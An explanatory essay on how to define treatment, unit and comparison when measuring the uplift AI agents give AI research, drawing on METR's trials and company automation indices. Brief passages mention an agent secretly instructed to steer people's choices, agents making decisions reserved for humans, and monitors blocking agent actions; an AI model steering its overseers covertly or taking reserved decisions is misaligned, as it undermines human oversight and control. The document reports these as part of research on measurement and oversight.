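# Defining the treatment when AI agents run research projects on their own

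## What a controlled comparison of a research tool requires

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much a tool adds to what people get done. For AI, uplift is the factor by which it multiplies some output. A group that finishes three projects with AI in the time it would otherwise need for two has an uplift of 1.5 in finished projects. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, want to measure uplift among their own staff, who use AI to write code, launch training runs and analyse results. An uplift figure is useful only if the output is specified, since the same AI system could triple the lines of code a group writes without changing the number of projects it finishes.

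An AI developer wants the figure for budgeting, because the sensible split of its money between researchers and computing power depends on how much each researcher gets done with AI's help. Outside bodies worry that if AI speeds up AI research, better AI will arrive sooner and may speed the research up again. Early warning of such a loop requires a way to measure it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial in 2025 with this in mind. It told the programmers it recruited that it wanted to know when models might "greatly speed up AI R&D work" and so set off a feedback loop, a statement reprinted in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

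The easiest evidence to collect would be a company's own record of output before and after it adopted AI. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI developer finished 100 projects in one year and 180 in the next, after it gave its researchers agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal by themselves. In the same twelve months it also hired more people, doubled its computing power and adopted better training methods. With those changes but no agents, it might have finished 150. The uplift from agents in finished projects is then 180/150, or 1.2, rather than the 1.8 we get by comparing the two years. The 150 is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the agents, and the company has no record of it.

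*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, lists three conditions for learning an effect by comparing someone with their own past: nothing carries over from the earlier period to the later one, the effect is the same in both periods, and the outcome without the treatment does not change over time. An AI developer that grows every year badly violates the third condition. It could try to correct for staff and computing power, but that would account only for the influences it measured, and Hernán and Robins stress that no test can show that it measured all the relevant ones.

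### METR's 2025 trial

METR avoided this problem by randomly choosing the tasks on which people could use AI, so that the same people did both kinds of work over the same months. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real work waiting to be done, such as bugs to fix and features to add, split long items into pieces of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each task to one of two groups. In the AI-allowed group, the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. In the AI-disallowed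 group, the programmer could use no generative AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

In a controlled comparison, the treatment is what one group gets and the other does not. In METR's study, it was permission to use AI. The comparison arm is the group without the treatment, together with whatever it uses instead, which in this study was the programmer's ordinary tools, including search engines. The unit of analysis is what is randomly assigned to a group and counted once in the results. METR randomized tasks rather than people, so every programmer worked under both conditions and a fast programmer could not make either one look better. The outcome was the programmer's own active working time, including repairs after a colleague had reviewed the code but not the days spent waiting for that review. METR paid programmers $150 an hour, because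 a bonus per task might have tempted them to split up tasks or lower their standards.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before any data come in. Becker and colleagues defined theirs as

*S* = (average completion time with AI allowed ÷ average completion time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that −50% would mean that AI halves the time and +100% that AI doubles it. They found +19%: tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. METR (2026) puts the interval around that figure at 2% to 39% longer, which is wide, and only just clear of zero. The plain ratio of average times came out higher still, at 34% longer, but chance had handed the AI-allowed group somewhat harder tasks. Programmers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for the average task in that group, against 106 in the other, and the 19% comes from a regression that takes these forecasts into account.

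The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning specialists predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. This is probably the most useful part of the trial for anyone considering a questionnaire instead of an experiment, because AI had increased the time taken, and even people who had spent weeks with the tools believed the opposite.

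The trial's design is still useful, but its result is out of date as a measure of AI. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, with models that are now several generations old. By early 2026 METR thought it likely that AI sped programmers up more than it had a year earlier, although a second trial gave only very weak evidence of how much.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

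Statisticians write the effect on a single task with two potential outcomes. Let *Y*(1) be the time the task would take if the programmer may use AI, and *Y*(0) the time the same task would take if not. The effect of the treatment on that task is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

in the notation that *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, also uses. Nobody ever sees both terms. Once the programmer has fixed the bug with AI, the time it would have taken without AI is a counterfactual for good. Random assignment gets round this for averages. Because a coin picked the groups, the AI-allowed tasks would on average have taken as long as the AI-disallowed ones did, had the programmers done them without AI, and so the second group can stand in for the missing half of the first.

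A study has to define its estimand first, because different ways of averaging can give opposite results. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a small task takes one hour without AI and two hours with it, and a big task takes ten hours without AI and eight with it. Average time falls from 5.5 hours to 5, so by METR's definition AI saves 9%. But the small task took twice as long and the big one 0.8 times as long, and the average of those two ratios is 1.4, or 40% slower. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Becker and colleagues run their regression on the logarithm of time, and they state that its result matches the ratio of averages if whatever the regression leaves unexplained is unrelated to the coin flip and the forecast. The two would not match in this example, because AI lengthens one task and shortens the other.

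All of this assumes that *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) each stand for one definite number, which consistency and no interference together ensure. Rubin (1980), in *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data*, combined these two conditions as the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, epidemiologists often use SUTVA to mean no interference alone, so the separate names are less ambiguous.

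Consistency requires that "treated" mean one definite thing, so that the outcome observed under a treatment is the potential outcome belonging to that treatment. Hernán and Robins give the example of a heart transplant that a patient would survive under one surgeon but not another, so "the effect of a transplant" on that patient has no single value. They add that "the effect of aspirin" is meaningless until somebody specifies the dose, the route, the number of days and what the patient takes otherwise. *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of course notes from Oxford, points out that a patient who loses ten kilos on a drug may not end up with the same risk of a heart attack as one who loses them through exercise. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes a study that ignores such differences as "comparing different treatments under the same label".

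Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out every experiment, since any treatment has variants if one looks closely enough. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which mothers may continue for weeks or months, with or without bottle-feeding as well. The usual answer is that variants are harmless if their effects do not differ meaningfully, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* cites Cole and Frangakis, among others, for this reading. Cole and Frangakis had argued that consistency is an assumption that may be false in a given study. Judea Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even where versions of a treatment have side effects. The dispute makes little practical difference to an experimenter. Someone who learns that "AI" made a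 task quicker still has to know which AI, and how people used it, before expecting the same result elsewhere.

Interference occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, a patient is so upset by a relative's transplant that he does not survive his own transplant. Vaccines are a common example, because vaccinating one person also lowers their neighbours' risk. With interference, a unit's outcome if treated, *Y*(1), depends on the treatments all the other units received, so there is a separate treatment effect for each way of assigning treatments to the others.

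*Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relays Spiegelman's view that SUTVA is "mostly not necessary" for valid inference because analysts can now model spillovers between units directly. The blogger agrees, but calls untangling spillovers an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data alone do not settle the answer and the analyst has to bring in reasonable prior beliefs. Spiegelman's view seems a fair correction to anyone who thinks interference makes valid inference impossible. But to model a spillover, the analyst must know roughly which units affect which and how, and must have data in which exposure to the spillover varies.

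### Why an assistant passes the test

METR's trial meets both conditions tolerably well. On consistency, the use of AI varied among the tasks where it was allowed. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, programmers on these tasks used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o in other cases, and in 16.4% of the tasks they prompted no model at all. The treatment is still definite because METR defined it as permission to use AI, so the effect includes whatever programmers do with that permission, including ignoring it. People who are free to ignore a tool can still lose time by having it. Becker and colleagues suggest that this happened because the programmers overrated the AI and kept using it where it did not help. The estimate would therefore change if either the tool or its users' judgement changed. On tasks where AI was banned, programmers used it anyway in 3 of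 the 54 recordings that METR checked, which is too few to weaken the contrast much.

Interference between tasks was slight because each task was small relative to its project. METR asked for projects with lists of "relatively independent" tasks, and a two-hour repair in a code base of a million lines seldom changes how long the next repair takes. The 16 programmers worked on 14 projects, and 12 of them were the only participant on their project. The most likely source of interference was the programmer, who did both kinds of task in any order and might have saved the AI-disallowed ones for when they felt fresh. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but say they cannot rule it out.

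A comparison of completion times also needs tasks that are defined in advance. METR fixed each task before randomizing whether AI was allowed, so programmers aimed at the same piece of work with or without it. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, code submissions or finished change requests, all of which can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI writes wordier code and people may cut the same work into smaller pieces. The amount of work in METR's tasks could still vary, since a programmer with AI might add tests or features that they would otherwise have skipped. Programmers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, though that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). Completion time alone does not show whether a task finished faster is also more valuable.

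The last requirement is that the comparison arm can do the task, which is so clearly true here that the requirement is easy to overlook. A programmer with five years on a project can fix its bugs without AI, though perhaps less comfortably, so researchers can measure *Y*(0), the number of minutes the work takes without AI.

A trial that meets these conditions gives a clear answer to one narrow question. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers hired through the freelancing site Upwork all wrote the same small web server. Those with the assistant finished 56% faster. Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the two results to task complexity. This is plausible, but the people and tools also differed. Each average is a sound estimate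 for its own tasks, people and tools, but comparing the two cannot show which of these caused the difference.

When agents carry a research project from question to result, while people set the goal, step in occasionally and judge the result, four things that METR could settle in advance are no longer fixed. The treatment includes every decision about how many agents run, how much computing power they use and how much people supervise them. The unit might be a task, a person, a project, or the agents and their supervisors as one group. The outcome changes because people take on projects that nobody would have started without agents. The comparison arm needs an alternative that could do the same work. That may have to be more researchers or more computing power, because the same people without AI might never finish.

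## What counts as the treatment when agents run whole projects

In METR's first trial, permission to use AI was a clearly defined treatment because the programmer stayed in charge of each task throughout, deciding what to ask for, reading the code that came back and keeping or discarding it. People who use agents give up parts of that role, and which parts varies from person to person. A survey would record the same answer, "uses AI", for a researcher who has an agent repair a plotting script and for one who asks a group of agents why a training method fails and reads their report a week later.

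We can tell such cases apart by asking who chooses the problem, who does the work, and who judges it and when. With assistance, a person chooses the problem, does the work, and judges each piece of AI output as it arrives. With delegation, a person still chooses the problem, but agents do the work and the person judges it at a few points along the way or at the end. In an autonomous project, agents also choose the problem, within whatever field and budget people have set, and decide which of their own results are good enough to build on. People may judge the project later, after the agents have already acted on those results.

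Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* distinguishes three levels of freedom in choosing a problem by describing how the work of the company's employees changes with experience. A newcomer gets an exact task, such as repairing a button. A more experienced colleague gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve the team's time. By the company's own account, in mid-2026 Claude could handle the middle level in engineering but was still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

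Whoever works out the method also makes many small choices about what to try next. Anthropic tested such choices at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point, and a separate Claude model that could see how the session ended judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better next step. The AI's step was judged better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice could be improved on, so these figures do not show that AI has better judgement than researchers. They do suggest that a person who delegates a project in 2026 is handing over different decisions from someone who delegated the same project a few months earlier.

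### Cases near the boundaries

If an agent works alone for three days on a question that a person chose, and the researcher corrects it twice, the treatment is delegation, but the corrections could move it towards assistance. Pointing out on the first day that the agent has loaded the wrong data leaves the question and the plan unchanged, whereas telling it on the second day to drop its hypothesis and test a different one takes back some of the decisions. Earlier corrections also matter more, because they affect every experiment that follows.

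A study can fix the rule for corrections in advance. For example, the researcher could read a one-page summary each evening and reply at most once. A project with two corrections and a project with none have then received the same treatment, and the number of corrections is one of the results. Sorting projects by the number of corrections would be a mistake, because researchers step in when a project is going badly. Corrected projects would therefore tend to look worse, even if every correction helped.

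A project Anthropic ran in 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

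The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem, so this was delegation. The judging was unusual because people did much of it before the work began, when they wrote the scoring rule. Such a rule covers only what its writers thought to include. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a problem that a high score gave no reason to expect.

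Even "direction-setting", the term for what people contributed, is ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it was the only meaningful role a human played in this project. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term for deciding both which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. By that definition, the agents did a good part of the direction-setting.

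Approval causes a similar difficulty. If agents propose five projects and a research manager picks one, the manager has formally chosen the problem, but from a list the agents wrote. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people picked the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have picked it anyway. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest a more useful check, which is to plant flawed proposals among the agents' real ones and count how many the person rejects. If a manager approves most of the planted proposals, the agents are in effect choosing the problem.

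### Scales of autonomy

The most prominent scale now in use comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks that go into AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
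|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
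| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted these levels for its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic found none of what it measured at level 5.

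Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The 26% figure could rise because a new model rates more generously, or because staff write down more of what their agents do. These effects probably don't fully explain a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months, but we should not put much weight on a change of a few points.

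The levels mainly grade who does the work and how closely people watch. Up to level 4 a person still supplies the request, so the 26% is delegation. Only at level 5, as Mint describes it, would an AI system identify the problem itself. By subtraction, at least 64% of the work was at level 3, where people direct closely. This fits what METR heard when it investigated Anthropic that autumn: staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much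 of this.

Pistillo and colleagues object to relying on a total. A figure of 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or every task in a quarter of the lines and none in the rest. In the second case, some research already runs with little human direction. They propose that companies report a level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. An experimenter needs the same detail because the two arrangements are different treatments with the same index value.

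Their other measure of direction-setting covers how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking, and whether they have permission to access training runs and the tests companies use to evaluate models. They contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model. Both might work without help, but the second can affect how a company trains and tests its next model. Further measures cover decisions that companies reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model, and any cases in which an agent made such a decision anyway.

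These are proposals for governments worried about losing control of AI. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing decisions about safety and deployment to agents. The rise doesn't establish this, because Level 4 by definition leaves approval with a person, and they write elsewhere in the same report that such decisions remain under human control. Still, it is helpful to measure permissions separately from the level of automation, because an agent with a large budget and one that must ask before every run could both be rated Level 4.

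### "Agents" is the name of a bundle

Researchers who give one group "agents" in an experiment have to make at least eight choices about what that means, and two companies could make all of them differently. The teams in this table are invented. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A token budget caps how many tokens the models may read and write, which limits inference compute, the computing power that runs the agents. Experiment compute is the computing power used for the training runs and tests the agents launch.

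| Component | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One already on sale | The company's most capable internal model |
| Software around the model | A code editor with chat | A system in which agents submit jobs, keep notes and message each other |
| Number of copies | 1 | 200 |
| Token budget | 5 million | 2 billion |
| Experiment compute | 8 chips for a week | 1,000 chips for a week |
| Permissions | Asks before every training run | Launches runs up to a set size |
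| Starting code | An empty folder | A working training script with known results |
| Supervision | A researcher who replies within minutes | A researcher who reads a summary each evening |

Real differences between models can be as large. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. At the upper end of agent numbers and budget, Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents to produce its machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

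Supervision is part of the treatment, but it is easy to leave out of the description because it looks like background. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If so, the same agents could finish much sooner under someone who answers quickly. Automatic supervision counts too. Mint reports that a monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. A company using the same model with a stricter monitor would be testing somewhat different agents.

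Replacing a team that uses an AI with the AI alone can also change the tasks in an experiment. In Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned teams of employees to program a robot dog with or without Claude's help, ending with the robot fetching a beach ball by itself. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with Claude working alone. It specified the model (Opus 4.7), the software (Claude Code) and the effort setting (the maximum), and ran three trials. It had to drop the step in which people steer the robot with the manufacturer's controller, and it did not time how long a researcher took to fetch the ball with the controller that Claude programmed. Only the remaining tasks allow a comparison between a team with Claude and Claude alone.

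### Averaging over versions

Statisticians have worked out what an experiment estimates when its treatment comes in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, extend the potential outcomes notation to *Y*(1, *k*), the outcome a unit would have if it received version *k* of the treatment. If the version a project gets is unrelated to anything else that affects its outcome, the average outcome in the treated group is

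*p*₁ × average of *Y*(1, 1) + *p*₂ × average of *Y*(1, 2) + …

where *p*₁ is the share of treated projects that got version 1, and so on. The experiment therefore estimates an average over whichever versions occurred, weighted by how often each one did.

The weights can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a project takes 10 weeks without agents, 9 weeks with Team A's version and 4 weeks with Team B's. If 80% of a company's treated projects get Team A's version and the rest get Team B's, they will take 8 weeks on average (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4), a saving of 20%. In a company with the opposite mix, they will take 5 weeks on average, a saving of 50%. Both averages are correct, although no project took 8 or 5 weeks. Reporting either result as "the effect of agents" would mislead anyone whose mix is different.

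The condition about how projects get their versions is unlikely to hold inside a company, because researchers will probably give more agents and computing power to the projects they care about most. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate of one effect, that of offering agents and letting staff distribute them as they did. But comparing the projects that received a version with those that did not no longer isolates that version's effect.

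The problem is worse without randomization. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argue that an observational estimate of the effect of body mass index on mortality mixes different ways of losing weight, from exercise to smoking, in unknown proportions, and so corresponds to no action a doctor could recommend. An automation index has the same problem if it is used to explain research output. A team may reach 26% AI-led work by running more agents, by checking them less or by taking on easier projects. A manager can't set the percentage directly, only the budgets and rules that lead to it.

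### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with the same basic design as the first. METR has data on 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part before, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

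METR called the data an unreliable signal. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex, in which an agent writes and runs code on its own, had spread among open-source programmers during 2025, so permission to use AI now covered much more than it had in February. When METR surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. Withholding such tasks can hide a large saving. For example, if a programmer submitted nine two-hour tasks on which AI saved no time and withheld one task that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the trial would show no saving. If all ten were included, AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%.

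METR's study had a selection problem, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and partly because more programmers refused to join a study in which they would do half their work without AI. Some who joined were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the programmers dropped the tasks after learning whether they could use AI. METR concludes that its estimates are likely a lower bound, but notes that the selection seems to affect a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias.

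The way people worked with agents caused other problems. Some programmers said they now attempted different types of task that suited agents, and that the quality of the code, tests or documentation differed between the two conditions. Some could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. If a programmer starts an agent at nine, does other work until eleven and then spends ten minutes checking the result, recording ten minutes leaves out the attention spent on writing instructions and switching between jobs. Recording over two hours counts the time from nine to eleven twice if the other work is also in the trial. METR judged these problems less severe than the selection problem, but they would grow if each programmer ran more agents at once.

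These problems arose with short tasks that programmers chose themselves and could describe beforehand. The treatment was still permission to use AI, and it was already hard to interpret before anyone in the trial handed a whole project to an agent.

### Testing a policy

One can object that medicine has always tested bundled treatments. The outcome of an operation depends on the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the ward, and a course of psychotherapy varies with the therapist, yet doctors run trials of both and use the results. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be able to test agents.

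A trial can define the treatment as a policy, meaning access to agents under stated rules. The rules would specify which models teams may use and what happens when a new one comes out. They would also limit tokens and experiment compute, list the actions that require permission, and specify who reads the agents' work and how often. As with permission to use AI in METR's first trial, whatever a team does within the rules is part of the treatment. A company deciding whether to adopt those rules would learn what it wants to know from such a trial, even if teams used their access very differently.

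The estimate is hard to generalize because it applies to those rules, those researchers and that stock of computing power, and it does not show which component produced the gain. If the policy cut project time by a third, another company could not tell whether to copy the model, the token budget or the habit of reading summaries each evening. Medical trials have the same limit, but later patients usually get much the same operation as the patients in the trial, whereas agents change faster. A policy of "the newest internal model", tested at Anthropic between February and August 2026, would have covered months when Claude led almost none of the work and months when it led about a quarter of it, and the average effect would describe neither period. Fixing the model for the whole trial makes the treatment definite again, but researchers may have moved on to a better model before the results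 are in.

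## How the unit of study changes from a person to a team of agents and overseers

A trial of a policy on agents has to assign the policy to a unit, which could be a task, a person, a project, a team, or a company's whole set of projects. With any of these units, the comparison assumes no interference, meaning that the policy assigned to one unit doesn't affect the outcomes of another. METR's two-hour tasks came close to meeting that assumption. But agents link pieces of work that used to be separate, and how much this matters depends on the unit.

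| Unit | What the comparison treats as independent | How agents can break this |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The time one task takes and the time the next one takes | One person attends to several tasks in the same minutes |
| Project | The result of one project and the result of the next | Projects compete for the same overseer, and agents pass findings between them |
| Person | One researcher's output and a colleague's | Colleagues oversee projects jointly, and their agents reuse each other's code |
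| Team of agents and overseers | One team's output and another's | Teams compete for the same computing power |
| Whole set of projects | One company's output and another's | Few ways remain, but each company has only one set |

Larger units contain more of the interference, but there are fewer of them. A company with 100 researchers who each oversee eight projects has 800 projects but, if the researchers work in teams of five, only 20 teams. A trial that compares 10 of those teams with the other 10 can detect only a large effect, because the two groups may differ a lot by chance. The experimenter therefore wants the smallest unit that still contains the interference.

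### One overseer, many projects

Earlier studies could assume that an hour of someone's working time belonged to one task. METR had to drop this assumption when it analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January 2026. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person had typed at least one message in it. Someone who typed into three sessions between 10:00 and 10:10 was counted as working for ten minutes, whereas adding up the sessions would have given thirty. This method gives a sensible total for a person's day but not the time spent on each task. METR concluded that analysts should not treat transcripts from the same individual as independent observations.

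The staff member with the largest estimated time saving also ran the most agents at once, 2.32 on average, not counting helpers those agents launched. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR warns that this doesn't show that running more agents caused the larger saving, and that the extra tasks people fit in by running agents in parallel may be worth less. But it thinks its 2025 trial may understate what AI can do, since programmers in that trial worked on one task at a time.

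Projects with the same overseer also interfere with each other, because the overseer's attention is divided among them. Let *Y*(1, *n*) be the result of an agent-run project whose overseer has *n* projects. The overseer may miss a mistake with *n* = 8 that they would catch with *n* = 1, so the effect of agents depends on *n*. Suppose a trial gives each researcher agents for one project and finds that those projects do well. If the company then lets each researcher run eight, each project gets a fraction of the attention it had in the trial, and the trial's estimate no longer applies.

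The projects without agents change as well. Suppose a researcher has two projects and spends 20 hours a week on each. One project, chosen by coin flip, gets agents and now needs only 5 hours a week, and the researcher puts the 15 hours saved into the other. Both projects finish sooner, so the difference between their finishing times understates what the agents contributed.

If a trial randomizes people instead of projects, the hours a person shifts between projects stay within one unit. But a project may still have several overseers in different arms of the trial, and one researcher may oversee one project while another with the same access oversees sixteen. The number of projects per overseer therefore has to be part of the treatment, or at least be measured as an outcome.

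The unit of study also affects how any saving is calculated. For example, a hypothetical researcher spends 40 hours a week on one project and gets 0.75 projects a week past review. With agents, the researcher spends the same 40 hours on eight projects, three of which pass.

- Human hours per project started fall from 40 to 5, or 8-fold.
- Human hours per project accepted fall from 53.3 (40 ÷ 0.75) to 13.3 (40 ÷ 3), or 4-fold.

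The two figures differ because the share of projects that pass has halved, from 75% to 37.5%. A manager who counts projects started would claim twice the saving of one who counts accepted projects. Neither would be counting the agents' cost, including what was spent on the five rejected projects. If an hour of the researcher's time costs $200, the 40 hours saved on each of the three accepted projects are worth $8,000, so the agents save money only if they cost less than $24,000 for the week.

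The example does not show why the pass rate fell. Agents may do worse work than the researcher, or the researcher may have been unable to check eight projects in 40 hours. If the researcher had overseen four projects for ten hours each and three of them had passed, the other four projects would have raised the cost without increasing the number that passed.

The number of projects someone can oversee also depends on their software. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a controlled study of 16 people who directed several coding agents at once. With an interface that helped them plan and track the sessions, participants completed more tickets (small items of work), ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. Some also felt less familiar with the code, and participants knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it. The sample is small, but the result suggests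 that we cannot treat an overseer's capacity as a fixed number of hours.

### Agents that share their work

An experimenter who is short of units can count 200 agents as 200 observations only if each agent worked separately. In Anthropic's project on weak supervision, nine agents posted their findings to a shared forum, so what one agent tried depended on what the others had already found. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together, according to Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. The article also warns that such swarms may be prone to groupthink, and if a hundred agents adopt the same wrong idea from a shared message, the experimenter has observed only one mistake.

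Agents that never communicate may still fail together, because copies of one model that start from the same code will tend to make the same errors. Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups of similar members:

effective number of observations = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same group. For 200 agents in a single group with a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 200 ÷ 20.9, or fewer than 10 observations. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives about 2. An analyst who treated all 200 agents as independent would report a margin of error several times too small.

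The correction doesn't help when a treatment leaks from one arm to the other. If half the agents on a forum get a better debugging tool and post what they learn with it, the other half benefit too, and the measured difference between the arms shrinks towards zero.

Experiments that a single agent runs one after another are not independent either. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. It ran roughly 100 experiments, each changing one thing, and kept and built on a change only if it beat the best design so far. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, so the average gain per experiment would describe hardly any of the experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin treat the ten weeks as a single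 run of a single agent, which seems right.

They also ran one experiment at a time, even though this took longer, because parallel runs make it harder to tell which change caused an improvement and why a run failed. A swarm finishes sooner but leaves a less clear record of what each agent contributed.

Most of these difficulties go away if we treat an agent-plus-overseer team as one producer of research. Such a team is a group of agents together with all the human time spent directing and checking them. Each team counts once in the results, however many agents it runs. Two teams count as separate observations only if each has its own agents, notes and copy of the code.

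The groups being compared also need separate budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of how agents have changed its research, unintentionally gives an example. In August, OpenAI restricted work with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one type of training and experiment fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone who had used the projects on other models as a comparison arm would have overstated the harm from the restriction, because those projects received most of the freed computing power.

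### Where the team ends

Safdar and Saadeldin call their agent the "sole researcher", and it did choose every hypothesis, write the code and interpret the results. They also list everything people did during the project. Before the run, people wrote the research question, the limits on design and computing power, and the procedure the agent had to repeat for each experiment. During the run, people told the agent to stop checking the job queue, gave it access to published papers, moved it to harder data and pointed out that it had stalled. They later asked for bolder ideas and suggested five directions as examples, and its later experiments included adaptations of all five. People also decided when to end the project.

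Some of these contributions made a large difference. The agent's progress stalled for dozens of experiments and recovered when it got access to the literature, although other parts of the procedure changed at the same time. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps to the human-written rule for keeping or discarding each change. A count of the hours behind this project should include the time people spent on that rule.

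A reasonable test for whether an hour of human work belongs to the team is whether it changed what the team produced or only measured it. A final reviewer who accepts or rejects a project without comment is outside the team, but one who sends it back with corrections that the agents carry out is part of it. Someone who wrote a scoring test is also part of the team if the agents run the test hundreds of times and keep whatever raises the score, even if that person wrote it months earlier. The hours spent writing starting code belong to the team too, but if twenty projects use the same code, researchers should count a twentieth of those hours toward each.

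Work by people outside the team still takes company time, so a study should report their hours on a separate line. Their hours can have a large effect. In the example of the 40-hour week, suppose a reviewer spends four hours on every project submitted and colleagues spend 12 hours a week on a scoring test that only the agents need.

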